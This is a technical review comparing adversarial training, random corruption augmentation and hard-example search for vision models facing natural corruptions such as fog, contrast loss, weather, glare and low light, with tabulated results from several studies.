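Fog and contrast account for about half of the drop in each average. Lower clean accuracy probably explains much of the rest. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the standard network. This loss of about 15 points is larger than its average loss on corrupted images. But accuracy in fog fell by 40 points, which is too much to be explained by lower clean accuracy alone.

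Ford and colleagues had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to test, so the two studies do not contradict each other on the same data. Rusak and colleagues' results show that the benefit on small images may not carry over to larger ones. ResNet-50's accuracy fell even in Gaussian noise, where the theory applies most directly.

### Training on the hardest noise

Rusak and colleagues proposed searching for the most damaging kind of noise instead of the most damaging change to each image. Their method, adversarial noise training, uses a small generator network to turn Gaussian noise into noise with a different distribution. The generator learns to raise the classifier's average loss, while the classifier learns to lower it. The noise has a fixed overall size, so the generator can't raise the loss just by making the noise stronger.

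In the basic version, the generator treats each pixel separately and so cannot produce shapes. A second version can produce patterns up to three pixels wide, some of which resemble snow. In each training batch, half the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator, and 20% have noise from earlier generators, which helps the classifier stay robust to it. About three times per epoch, a new generator starts from scratch in case the old one has stopped finding harder noise.

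The table shows accuracy with ResNet-50. The last column leaves out the noise corruptions, because three of the five networks trained on noise.

| Training | Clean | All ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise, separate pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, small patterns | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
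| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came from random noise of a well-chosen strength. Searching for harder noise added only 0.6 points on the other corruptions. Allowing small patterns removed that gain but raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%. AugMix did better than any of the noise methods on the non-noise corruptions.

Adversarial noise training avoided the collapse on fog and contrast. The basic version lowered accuracy in fog only from 46% to 44% and raised accuracy on the contrast corruption from 39% to 43%. It also raised accuracy under small pixel attacks from 18.1% to 28.6%. Training with random Gaussian noise raised it almost as much, to 28.1%, which supports Ford and colleagues' link between noise and adversarial errors.

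### How much the radius explains

Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had used adversarially trained networks without adjusting the radius. They trained ResNet-18 with a range of radii and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, where standard training reached 74.6% accuracy. Adversarial training reached 73.8% with the usual radius of 8/255, but 82.7% with 1/255. A larger radius lowers clean accuracy, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the added stability. The smaller radius may also avoid most of the memorisation of hard examples that Lee and colleagues saw under strong attacks.

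The perturbation radius explains only part of the disagreement. Ford and colleagues' network gained 4.6 points on CIFAR-10-C when trained with a radius of 8/255, but the same radius brought no gain in Kireev and colleagues' test. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to Ford and colleagues' larger network and other training settings.

Results on larger images were also much weaker. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the best radius was chosen for each way of measuring perturbation size.

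| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Calibration error under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, p = ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, p = 2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial, p = ∞ | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial, p = 2 | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |

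A suitable radius prevented the large losses that Rusak and colleagues had found, but the gain on ImageNet-100 was less than one point. Calibration improved clearly on CIFAR-10 but barely on ImageNet-100, where it got worse with p = ∞.

Adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch was again a strong alternative, giving 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 55.2% on ImageNet-100's corrupted images. But both tests include noise. Without the three noise types, Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C scores average 83.9% for random noise, 83.8% for adversarial training with p = 2, and 80.1% for standard training. Random noise and adversarial training were therefore about equally good on the other corruptions, and random noise needs no search.

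Training with noise works better when half the batch is left clean. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every image, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was only 80.5%. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.05 almost always moves an image by about 2.8, so the network trains on hardly any images at shorter distances. Its loss was lowest near the noise level used in training and higher for both stronger noise and clean images. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it limits the loss everywhere within the radius.

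Adding adversarial training to random augmentation can also improve accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues developed a version that limits changes to the network's internal signals as well as to the pixels, which comes closer to limiting how different the altered image looks from the original. Adding it to AugMix raised corruption accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on ImageNet-100. AugMix alone still did better than any form of adversarial training alone.

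### Why fog and contrast get worse

A smaller radius reduces the harm to accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions but does not remove it. The table gives the CIFAR-10-C accuracy that Kireev and colleagues measured for different radii with p = 2, where a radius of 0 means standard training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 types | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
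| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

The radius with the best average score was 0.1, but accuracy at that radius was 11 points lower in fog and 13 points lower on contrast than with standard training. An engineer who chose the radius by average score would not notice either loss.

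*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explained the pattern by spatial frequency. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, which is carried by high frequencies, while fog and lower contrast mainly affect gradual changes in light and dark across the image. Attacks on a standard network mostly use high frequencies, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore fine detail and depend more on gradual changes. This helps against noise but leaves the network more vulnerable to fog.

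Yin and colleagues added wave patterns of one frequency at a time to CIFAR-10 images. A network with standard training was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both made networks much more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the very lowest. With noise confined to a narrow band around the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

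In another experiment, without adversarial training, Yin and colleagues put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies, which forced it to rely on low ones. Accuracy improved on noise and blur but fell on fog and contrast, as it does with adversarial training. This is good evidence that relying on low frequencies can cause the drop in accuracy on fog and contrast.

However, frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the mildest fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9%, and in the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%.

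A likely reason is that fog does more than add a pattern to the image. It also makes the existing differences between pixels fainter, as lower contrast does:

$$x' = \bar{x} + c\,(x-\bar{x})$$

Here x̄ is the image's average brightness and c is the share of contrast that remains. If c is 0.1, a brightness difference of 51/255 across an edge shrinks to about 5/255. An attack with a radius of 8/255 can erase differences of up to 16/255 by darkening the brighter side and brightening the darker one. Training against such attacks therefore encourages a network to ignore faint edges, which may be the only edges left in thick fog.

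This would explain why the harm grows with the radius and why training on fog-like noise did not help, since that noise does not make edges fainter. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) provides some support, reporting that adversarial training made CLIP's image encoder much less sensitive to small pixel variations. None of these studies tested the explanation directly.

Adversarial training need not reduce accuracy in fog. Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp, which trains on both clean and adversarial images but keeps separate normalisation statistics for each. Its accuracy in fog was 88.2%, almost the same as with standard training, although its accuracy under the contrast corruption still fell to 68.6%. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, which applies a varied set of image operations, improved accuracy on nearly all corruptions. But these operations include changes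 to contrast and brightness, so some of the test corruptions were similar to changes used in training.

### What this implies for lighting effects

On this evidence, adversarial training is a poor choice for many lighting effects because they are smooth changes across an image. Low sun can spread light over the lens, which reduces contrast much as fog does. Low light brings pixel values closer together, which also makes edges fainter.

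Uniform brightening seems to be much less of a problem. In Kireev and colleagues' test with a radius of 0.1, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the brightness corruption by 1.3 points and clean accuracy by 1.5. For Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, it lowered brightness accuracy by about 17 points and clean accuracy by about 15. In both cases, it did little or no damage beyond the loss of clean accuracy. Brightening shifts neighbouring pixels in the same direction and keeps most of the difference between them, so edges remain visible until the image is overexposed. This is another reason not to treat the brightness corruption as a test of glare.

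The effect of adversarial training on night images is harder to predict because these images combine low contrast with sensor noise, and the training may help with the noise. Hard-edged shadows and streaks of lens flare also contain high frequencies. The frequency account is a reason for concern about these effects, but it cannot replace tests such as the traffic-sign comparisons described later.

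### Transformers and large pretrained models

Most of the evidence above comes from convolutional networks trained on at most about a million images. In recent tests on transformers, a newer type of network, and on models pretrained on far more data, adversarial training also worsened performance under fog and contrast changes. Its benefit against noise was less consistent.

The most detailed results come from *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), which compared four image encoders in LLaVA, a language model that describes images and answers questions about them. An image encoder is the network that turns an image into input for the language model. One encoder was ordinary CLIP. Two others, FARE and Sim-CLIP, are versions of CLIP with a limited amount of adversarial training added afterwards. The fourth, ViT-G, was adversarially trained from the start on a web-scale dataset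 of billions of images. All three adversarially trained encoders used a radius of 4/255.

Malik and colleagues measured how much the quality of LLaVA's captions fell between severity 1 and severity 5. Lower numbers are better.

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 56.7% |
| Contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Brightness | 3.9% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 7.2% |
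| Snow | 13.6% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 25.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 27.9% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.2% |

Severe contrast loss made the captions from all three adversarially trained encoders almost worthless. Training on far more data reduced the damage from fog but not from contrast loss. FARE and Sim-CLIP also did worse than CLIP in noise, unlike the adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C. Malik and colleagues suggest that the added training damaged the general abilities CLIP had gained from its original data. ViT-G, which did not start from CLIP, did slightly better than CLIP in noise.

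These figures are not accuracy scores, and they leave out any damage already present at severity 1. ViT-G has about three times as many parameters as the CLIP encoder, so the two differ in size as well as scale of training. Smaller radii might have done less harm, but Malik and colleagues did not report corruption results for them.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reached a similar overall conclusion on a wider range of tasks. It compared CLIP with adversarially trained versions on classification, segmentation and answering questions about images, using naturally difficult images rather than attacks. The adversarially trained versions did worse in most cases.

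In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) aim directly at stability under corruption. They argue that findings about attacks may not apply to natural corruptions, which often change the structure of a whole image. Their method compares a network's early internal signals on clean and altered images, keeps the filters whose signals change least, and replaces the rest with modified copies of the ones it kept. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%, but lowered its clean accuracy by about one point. In Rusak and colleagues' test, adversarial training had lowered ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 29.1%.

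*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" to describe training on two families of common corruptions rather than on pixel attacks. The resulting transformers were more confident in their correct answers and reached them in earlier layers, but this is not evidence about PGD training.

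## Hard, random and adversarial training compared directly

Few studies have trained the same network separately on hard examples, random corruptions and adversarial pixel attacks, then tested each version on natural corruption. Most of these studies use small images of traffic signs and house numbers. In all of them, adding realistic corruption to the training images helps much more than adversarial training does, but the results differ on whether it is worth searching for the hardest version of the corruption.

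### Snow and rain on traffic signs

The most recent comparison, from January 2026, is by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. They trained sign classifiers to cope with the snow and rain in CURE-TSR. The training set had 19,610 clean images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They added the snow or rain with a learned generator of the type Robey and colleagues used. Standard training used only the clean images. The other methods paired each clean image with an altered copy and minimised the sum of the two losses. Adversarial training used a radius of 8/255 and ten PGD steps.

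The table shows accuracy at severity 5, the heaviest weather in the test, for networks also trained at severity 5. Each figure is the average of five runs with different random seeds.

| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial | below 70% | 54.0% |
| Random draw | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Worst of ten draws | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Gradient search | 75.8% | 62.8% |

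In snow, a single random draw from the generator did as well as choosing the worst of ten draws or using gradient search, so the generator accounts for the whole gain. In rain, a random draw gained 1.3 points over standard training, the worst of ten gained about the same, and gradient search gained 4.9.

Calibration improved more consistently than accuracy. In both kinds of weather, standard and adversarial training had calibration errors above 30% at severity 5, while all the methods that used the generator had errors of about 20 to 22%. In rain, the network trained on random draws was barely more accurate than the standard one, but its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. If both networks were overconfident throughout, the standard one had an average confidence of at least 88% and the other about 80%, which is still much too high given that both misread two signs in five.

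These differences matter mainly in severe weather. In snow at severity 2, adversarial training already reached 96.6%, compared with 97.2% for the best method that combines random draws with gradient search.

### Training severity

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also ran each training method with milder corruption, at severity 2. In heavy rain at test severity 5, this raised the result for random draws from 59.2% to 66.1% and for gradient search from 62.8% to 70.2%. Lowering the training severity added about 7 points, while replacing random draws with gradient search added about 4.

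Oddly, training on lighter rain gave the best results in heavy rain, possibly because the generator's heaviest rain hid many of the signs and left the network little to learn from. The study did not check how many generated images a person could still read.

Snow showed the opposite pattern. In the heaviest snow, two of the methods did 2 to 3 points better after training at severity 5 than at severity 2. In mild snow, training at severity 2 gave slightly better calibration. For gradient search, the calibration error was 3.6%, compared with 4.1% after training at severity 5. An engineer could not have predicted from the snow results which severity to use for rain, so the severity has to be chosen using a separate set of validation images.

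### Whether the search made a reliable difference

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used Welch's t-test to check whether gradient search beat random draws at the better training severity for each corruption. The test compares two averages and allows the groups to have different variances. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

| Test at severity 5 | Difference, random minus search (95% interval) | p-value |
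|---|---|---|
| Snow, accuracy | −1.3 to 1.9 points | 0.650 |
| Snow, calibration error | −1.0 to 1.6 points | 0.591 |
| Rain, accuracy | −7.2 to −1.0 points | 0.016 |
| Rain, calibration error | −2.2 to 5.4 points | 0.343 |

Only the rain accuracy result, 70.2% against 66.1%, was significant. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because four independent tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one result at the 0.05 level when no real difference exists. The usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The researchers also chose which methods to compare by their scores on the same test images. However, five runs per method are too few to rule out modest differences, and the interval for calibration in rain includes a 5-point advantage for gradient search.

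Most of the improvement over standard training came from realistic corruption rather than the search. In rain, at the better training severity, random draws from the generator added 8.2 points, about two-thirds of the total improvement, and the search added a further 4.1. In snow, the search added nothing measurable.

Gradient search ranks first overall in the paper by mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 for each test it wins, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on, and these scores are averaged over all severities for both accuracy and calibration. Gradient search trained at severity 5 scored 0.506, and random draws did not make the top five. However, a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 4 points under this measure.

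### Limits of the snow and rain study

The generator learned the same corruption that the test used, as in Robey and colleagues' experiments, so the results do not cover unseen corruptions. The weather in CURE-TSR is also simulated, which may make it easier to imitate than real weather. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues list the single dataset, the two corruptions and the small network among the study's limits. The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so the study is far from a test of a car's camera system.

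The comparison with AugMix is unreliable. AugMix scored about 55% in the heaviest snow and 29.7% in the heaviest rain, where its calibration error was 54.6%. The researchers left out its usual consistency loss, which penalises different predictions for an image and its altered copies. This omission put AugMix at a disadvantage, but it hardly explains a score 28 points below standard training. In the group's earlier work on brightness and contrast, AugMix had matched or beaten the generator-based methods on accuracy.

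### Comparisons with PGD on other nuisances

Robey and colleagues ran a similar comparison on seven changes in conditions, with a classifier of the same design. For house numbers and German traffic signs, they used real photographs sorted by pixel values. In the brightness test on German signs, for example, the training images had average pixel values below 40 out of 255, and the test images had averages above 170. The snow, haze and rain images came from CURE-TSR. Random augmentation used three corrupted copies of each image, and both searches used k = 10.

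| Test | Standard | Adversarial | Random | Worst of ten | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| German signs, dark to bright | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| German signs, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
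| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 53.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 50.9% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 62.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Compared with standard training, adversarial training scored about a point lower on average, and random draws scored about 20 points higher. Worst-of-ten selection was within 2.5 points of random draws every time. Gradient search was erratic, beating random draws by more than 14 points on the brightness of German signs but trailing them by more than 14 on three other tests.

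The generator gave these methods an advantage, because it had learned from unlabelled images of the test condition. Robey and colleagues reduced this advantage in their experiment that used level 2 haze for training and level 5 for testing. They repeated it with snow, rain and loss of colour. Worst-of-ten selection still beat standard training by 8 to 23 points, depending on the corruption. In rain, it reached 74.8%, compared with 66.9% for standard training and 60.5% for adversarial training. Adversarial training did 6 points better than standard training in haze, but 14 points worse on signs that had lost their colour.

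Small differences between these results are weak evidence that one method is better. On house numbers going from dark to bright, worst-of-ten selection scores 70.9% in the paper's main comparison but 82.6% in its experiment on the value of k, for what appears to be the same task.

### Conflicting results for gradient search

Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reports related experiments with different settings. In one, the generator and every classifier were trained on CURE-TSR images from levels 0 and 1. The table gives accuracy at level 5.

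| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | One random draw | Worst of ten | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 52.8% | 56.1% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 58.3% |
| Loss of colour | 69.5% | 74.3% | 80.3% | 80.6% | 69.7% |
| Shadow | 76.4% | 73.6% | 81.0% | 79.5% | 76.0% |
| Haze | 51.2% | 51.1% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 47.0% |
| Rain | 80.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.6% | 63.3% |

Training on one random draw and training on the worst of ten again gave almost equal results, averaging 74.0% and 74.1%. Gradient search averaged 62.9%, which is below standard training. It scored 17 points below standard training in rain, the only condition in which Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found a significant advantage for it. The two studies used different training severities and different training images, and neither shows which difference matters.

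The results for brightness on German signs conflict in a similar way. Gradient search had the best result by a wide margin in the 2020 paper, but it came last of the generator-based methods in the dissertation's version of the test, which used the ten most common signs. It scored 74.8%, compared with 79.1% for worst-of-ten selection and 82.0% for random augmentation with five copies per image. Standard training scored 65.0% and adversarial training 67.6%.

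On overexposed CURE-TSR signs, gradient search using a generator trained on German signs reached 72.8% accuracy, while standard training, random draws and worst-of-ten selection all reached about 66%. Gradient search can therefore help with a lighting effect even when random draws do not.

The design of the classifier also mattered. Robey tested four small networks on dark images of house numbers. Training with a single random draw gave between 76% and 83% accuracy, and worst-of-ten selection was within half a percentage point of that on every network. Gradient search ranged from 32% to 62%. It did poorly even though all these figures are the highest test accuracies reached at any point in training, which makes every method look better.

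Robey suggests that gradient search covers only the area near its starting point, while random draws cover the whole range of the corruption. If so, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' hybrid methods should outperform ordinary gradient search. In the heaviest rain, however, the hybrid that started from the worst of ten random draws scored 60.1%, compared with 62.8% for gradient search. This result does not support Robey's explanation, though the explanation may still be right for some generators.

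Training with the generator sometimes reduced accuracy in mild conditions. In the dissertation, accuracy on signs with slight loss of colour was 88.4% after standard training and 85.0% after training on either one random draw or the worst of ten draws. Measuring accuracy only at severity 5 can therefore miss a loss in milder conditions, which are far more common on the road.

### Training on natural perturbations

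Two further studies compared adversarial training with training on random natural corruptions, without searching for hard examples. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) adjusted the strength of each corruption, and the radius of the pixel attacks, until a standard network lost 10 points of accuracy, so that all would be equally damaging. The natural corruptions were elastic stretching, a wave-like distortion, occlusion, Gaussian noise, reduced colour saturation and blur. The five datasets included photographs of bird species, car models and animals.

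Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets. It also made natural corruption more harmful, in some cases doubling the original 10-point loss. Training on random natural corruption mostly preserved clean accuracy. It also reduced the loss from pixel attacks, on two datasets from 10 points to about 2 or 3. Gulshad and colleagues repeated the adversarial training with five PGD steps instead of ten, adjusting the radius to keep the 10-point loss, and found little change except on the bird dataset.

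Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, added a sixth dataset, STL-10, which has ten broad object classes. They trained on clean images first and introduced the corrupted copies later. Training on the best natural corruption raised clean accuracy from 93.2% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.6% to 91.8% on STL-10. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on every dataset except STL-10, where it also helped against all six natural corruptions. Its effect on accuracy under natural corruption was worst on datasets with many similar classes, such as bird species. Telling these apart depends on small details, which adversarial training may teach a network to ignore.

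In another test on CIFAR-10, Gulshad and Smeulders trained a network on images that combined stretching, occlusion, noise and reduced saturation. This training reduced the accuracy loss from two corruptions it did not include, from about 10 points to 5.1 for wave distortion and 3.6 for blur. They also varied the strength of the training corruption. Clean accuracy was highest when the corruption lowered a standard network's accuracy by 10 points, rather than 5 or 20. This is another reason to tune training severity, although this result is for clean images.

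These studies favour training with random natural corruption over adversarial training, but they provide no direct evidence on lighting. Reducing saturation changes an image's colour without darkening it or adding glare.

### Whether the adversarial baseline was fair

In Kireev and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training lost all its benefit at a perturbation radius of 8/255. The studies by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues and by Robey and colleagues both used that radius. Both found that adversarial training did no better than standard training on average, as would be expected with an untuned radius.

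Robey's dissertation gives a much larger radius of 0.3, or about 77/255. Elsewhere it uses 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so 0.3 is an unusual choice for colour photographs. The 2020 paper and the dissertation state radii that differ almost tenfold, yet both report a score of 43.6% for adversarial training on darkened CURE-TSR signs, and six other adversarial scores also match exactly. One of the stated radii is probably wrong for those experiments, but it is unclear which.

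Gulshad and colleagues' rule of a 10-point loss is less arbitrary, but it produces a very small radius. For CIFAR-10, Gulshad and Smeulders report an average squared pixel change of 0.02 for the attack, compared with 11.79 for Gaussian noise. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, the typical change was about 0.14 of one step, which suggests a radius well below 1/255. Matching the damage to a standard network also doesn't ensure that the two training methods are equally well tuned. It would be fairer to choose the radius by accuracy on a separate set of corrupted images, as an engineer would choose the training severity.

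Tuning the radius used in adversarial training would probably not reverse the main result. Training on random draws beat adversarial training by about 20 points on average in Robey and colleagues' seven tests, far more than the 9 points that a better radius added on CIFAR-10-C. The gap in the Lincoln Laboratory's rain test was only 5 points at training severity 5, and a smaller radius might have closed it.

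### Accuracy, calibration and cost

No single study reports everything needed to compare the approaches, so the table below combines results from three. The accuracy column shows the average across Robey and colleagues' seven tests. The calibration errors are Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' figures for the heaviest rain, after training at severity 5. Clean accuracy comes from the AugMax experiment on CIFAR-100, with AugMix as the random method and AugMax as the gradient search. Only values in the same column can be compared.

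The last two columns count the forward and backward passes per batch in the Lincoln Laboratory's set-up, including those for the clean images.

| Training | Corruption accuracy | Calibration error | Clean accuracy | Classifier passes | Generator passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.0% | over 30% | 78.0% | 2 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 48.1% | over 30% | 60.9% | 24 | 0 |
| Random | 68.5% | 20–22% | 78.2% | 4 | 1 |
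| Worst of ten | 69.4% | 20–22% | – | 13 | 10 |
| Gradient search | 64.2% | 20.6% | 78.5% | 24 | 21 |

A smaller radius would probably avoid most of the loss of clean accuracy under adversarial training, as it did for Kireev and colleagues.

The number of passes alone does not determine training time. Random draws took longer than adversarial training despite needing 20 fewer classifier passes, so one pass through the generator must have taken longer than roughly 20 passes through the tiny classifier. A real perception network would be much larger. If a pass through it took as long as a pass through the generator, a batch would take 5 units of time with random draws, 23 with worst-of-ten selection, 24 with adversarial training and 45 with gradient search.

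Another practical advantage of random draws is that they do not depend on the current state of the classifier, so an engineer can generate the corrupted images once, store them and reuse them for other networks. For 100 passes through 19,610 images of this size, the stored copies would take up about 6 gigabytes without compression. Both kinds of search have to run the generator during every training run, because the hardest version of an image changes as the network learns.

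## Training against glare, flare, shadow and darkness

Most studies of training against lighting effects use recorded images or random artificial lighting, and few search for the hardest examples. How much training can help depends on how much detail the light leaves in the image. A traffic sign in shadow usually keeps enough detail for a network to learn to read it, but a completely washed-out sign has none.

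### How lighting changes an image

A simple formula covers most lighting effects. Let R be the light that a point in the scene sends to the camera in good conditions, on a scale where 1 is the most the sensor can record. The recorded value is then roughly

$$I = \min\big(1,\; g\,(sR + F) + n\big)$$

Here s is the share of the light that remains in shadow or darkness, F is stray light, g is the camera's amplification and n is noise. Stray light is light from a bright source, such as low sun, that scatters inside the lens. Small scratches and manufacturing flaws make the scattering worse, as Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) explain in *PaniCar*, a study of flashing emergency lights. The minimum in the formula represents saturation, where the camera records any value above 1 as 1.

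The example is a speed-limit sign with black digits (R = 0.1) on a white background (R = 0.8). The table assumes no noise, no amplification and the usual 256 levels of brightness.

| Condition | Digits | Background | What remains of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 0.10 | 0.80 | Everything |
| Shadow, s = 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.20 | Background still 8 times as bright |
| Mild flare, F = 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.95 | Same difference, but background only 3.8 times as bright |
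| Strong flare, F = 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Near darkness, s = 0.001 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

A network can learn to read the sign in shadow or mild flare because the digits still stand out. This fits the gains of 10 to 20 points Robey found from training for changes in traffic sign brightness. In the last two rows the digits have disappeared, so training cannot help.

A camera can respond to darkness by amplifying the signal or lengthening the exposure, but amplification also increases the noise, and a long exposure blurs moving objects. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that night frames in one driving dataset were about 100 times darker than well-lit ones. With the sensor noise assumed in the paper's simulations, a pixel that collects 2,500 electrons in good light varies randomly by about 2%. With 100 times less light, the variation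 is nearly 30%, and amplifying the image afterwards does not reduce that percentage.

Lighting can also change colour, though shadows mainly reduce lightness. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared shadowed and unshadowed areas in 400 photographs. Shadows reduced lightness to an average of 43% of its value outside the shadow, but left the two colour channels at 99% and 90%. A coloured lamp has a different effect because s then has separate values for red, green and blue. Under pure blue light, a red object reflects very little and looks almost black.

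### What training on ordinary images cannot recover

An ordinary camera can capture brightnesses that differ by a factor of about 1,000 in one image. An event camera, in which each pixel signals when its brightness changes by more than a set proportion, can handle a factor of more than a million. If an event camera detects objects that an ordinary camera misses, the ordinary image may never have contained the detail needed to detect them.

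Feng and Zhou tested this with PEOD, a set of driving recordings in which a beam splitter gave an ordinary camera and an event camera the same view. They ran the detector YOLOv8x on the ordinary images, before and after training it on PEOD, and the detector EvRT-DETR on the events. They counted a frame as low light if at least 95% of its pixels were nearly black, and as overexposed if at least 10% were nearly white. The table shows average precision in per cent.

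| Lighting | Ordinary camera, no PEOD training | Ordinary camera, trained | Event camera | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 9.0 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Overexposed | 37.8 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Well lit | 37.8 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 44.7 |

Training more than doubled the ordinary camera's score in low light, which shows that many objects were still detectable in the dark images. But the event detector found 6,669 low-light objects that the trained ordinary detector missed, and missed 542 that the ordinary detector found. In low light, the event detector found 69% of people and the ordinary detector 38%. For people who appeared small in the image, the figures were 30% and 3%.

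Lost information probably does not explain the whole gap, because the two detectors also differed in design and earlier training. Another event detector, with no earlier training, scored 19.4 in low light, lower than the trained ordinary detector. Counting detections of any confidence, rather than only those above 0.1, also narrowed EvRT-DETR's lead from 5.9 points to 3.2.

In a second experiment, Feng and Zhou compared the same scenes at different light levels by simulating progressively less light in brighter recordings. They assumed that the ordinary camera could amplify its signal by at most 16 times. The trained ordinary detector kept 87% of its score with an eighth of the original light, 36% with a 64th and 18% with a 128th. The event detector lost much less if darkness reduced only the number of events, but it kept 33% to 49% of its score if sensor noise also stayed at its daytime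 level. The simulation probably overstated the ordinary camera's losses, because its real scores at night had fallen less.

Saturation caused a similar failure in a rendered video of a vehicle leaving a tunnel. At one moment, when daylight saturated 35% of the pixels, the ordinary detector found none of the three labelled vehicles and the event detector found two. However, the ordinary detector scored higher over the whole tunnel run.

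Training lowered the ordinary detector's score on the overexposed PEOD frames from 37.8 to 23.8, possibly because few training frames were overexposed. Most of the overexposed test frames were daytime scenes with a saturated sky or tunnel exit, in which the objects remained visible. Training mostly on dark scenes can therefore make a detector worse at finding visible objects in overexposed ones.

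### Training on real sun glare

Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) tested in *GLARE* whether training on recorded glare helps a detector find traffic signs in glare. Their GLARE dataset contains 2,157 images from 33 dashboard-camera videos filmed around Orlando, Florida. The images include a visible sun, bright clouds hiding the sun, and glare made worse by the camera's settings. They trained seven detectors on GLARE, on LISA (an American sign dataset without strong sun glare), or on both, and tested them all on glare images.

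| Training images | Average over seven detectors (mAP) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, without glare | 19.4 | 10.0 | 31.2 |
| GLARE only | 39.6 | 34.6 | 45.2 |
| Both | 45.3 | 41.1 | 49.8 |

The paper's text gives an average score of 42.3 for training on both GLARE and LISA, but the seven scores in its table average 45.3. All seven detectors scored highest when trained on both, so adding glare images to the ordinary ones worked better than replacing them. Earlier training on COCO, a general object dataset, raised YOLOv8's score from 41.0 to 44.4 when the detector was then trained on GLARE, but lowered it from 15.0 to 12.6 when it was then trained on LISA.

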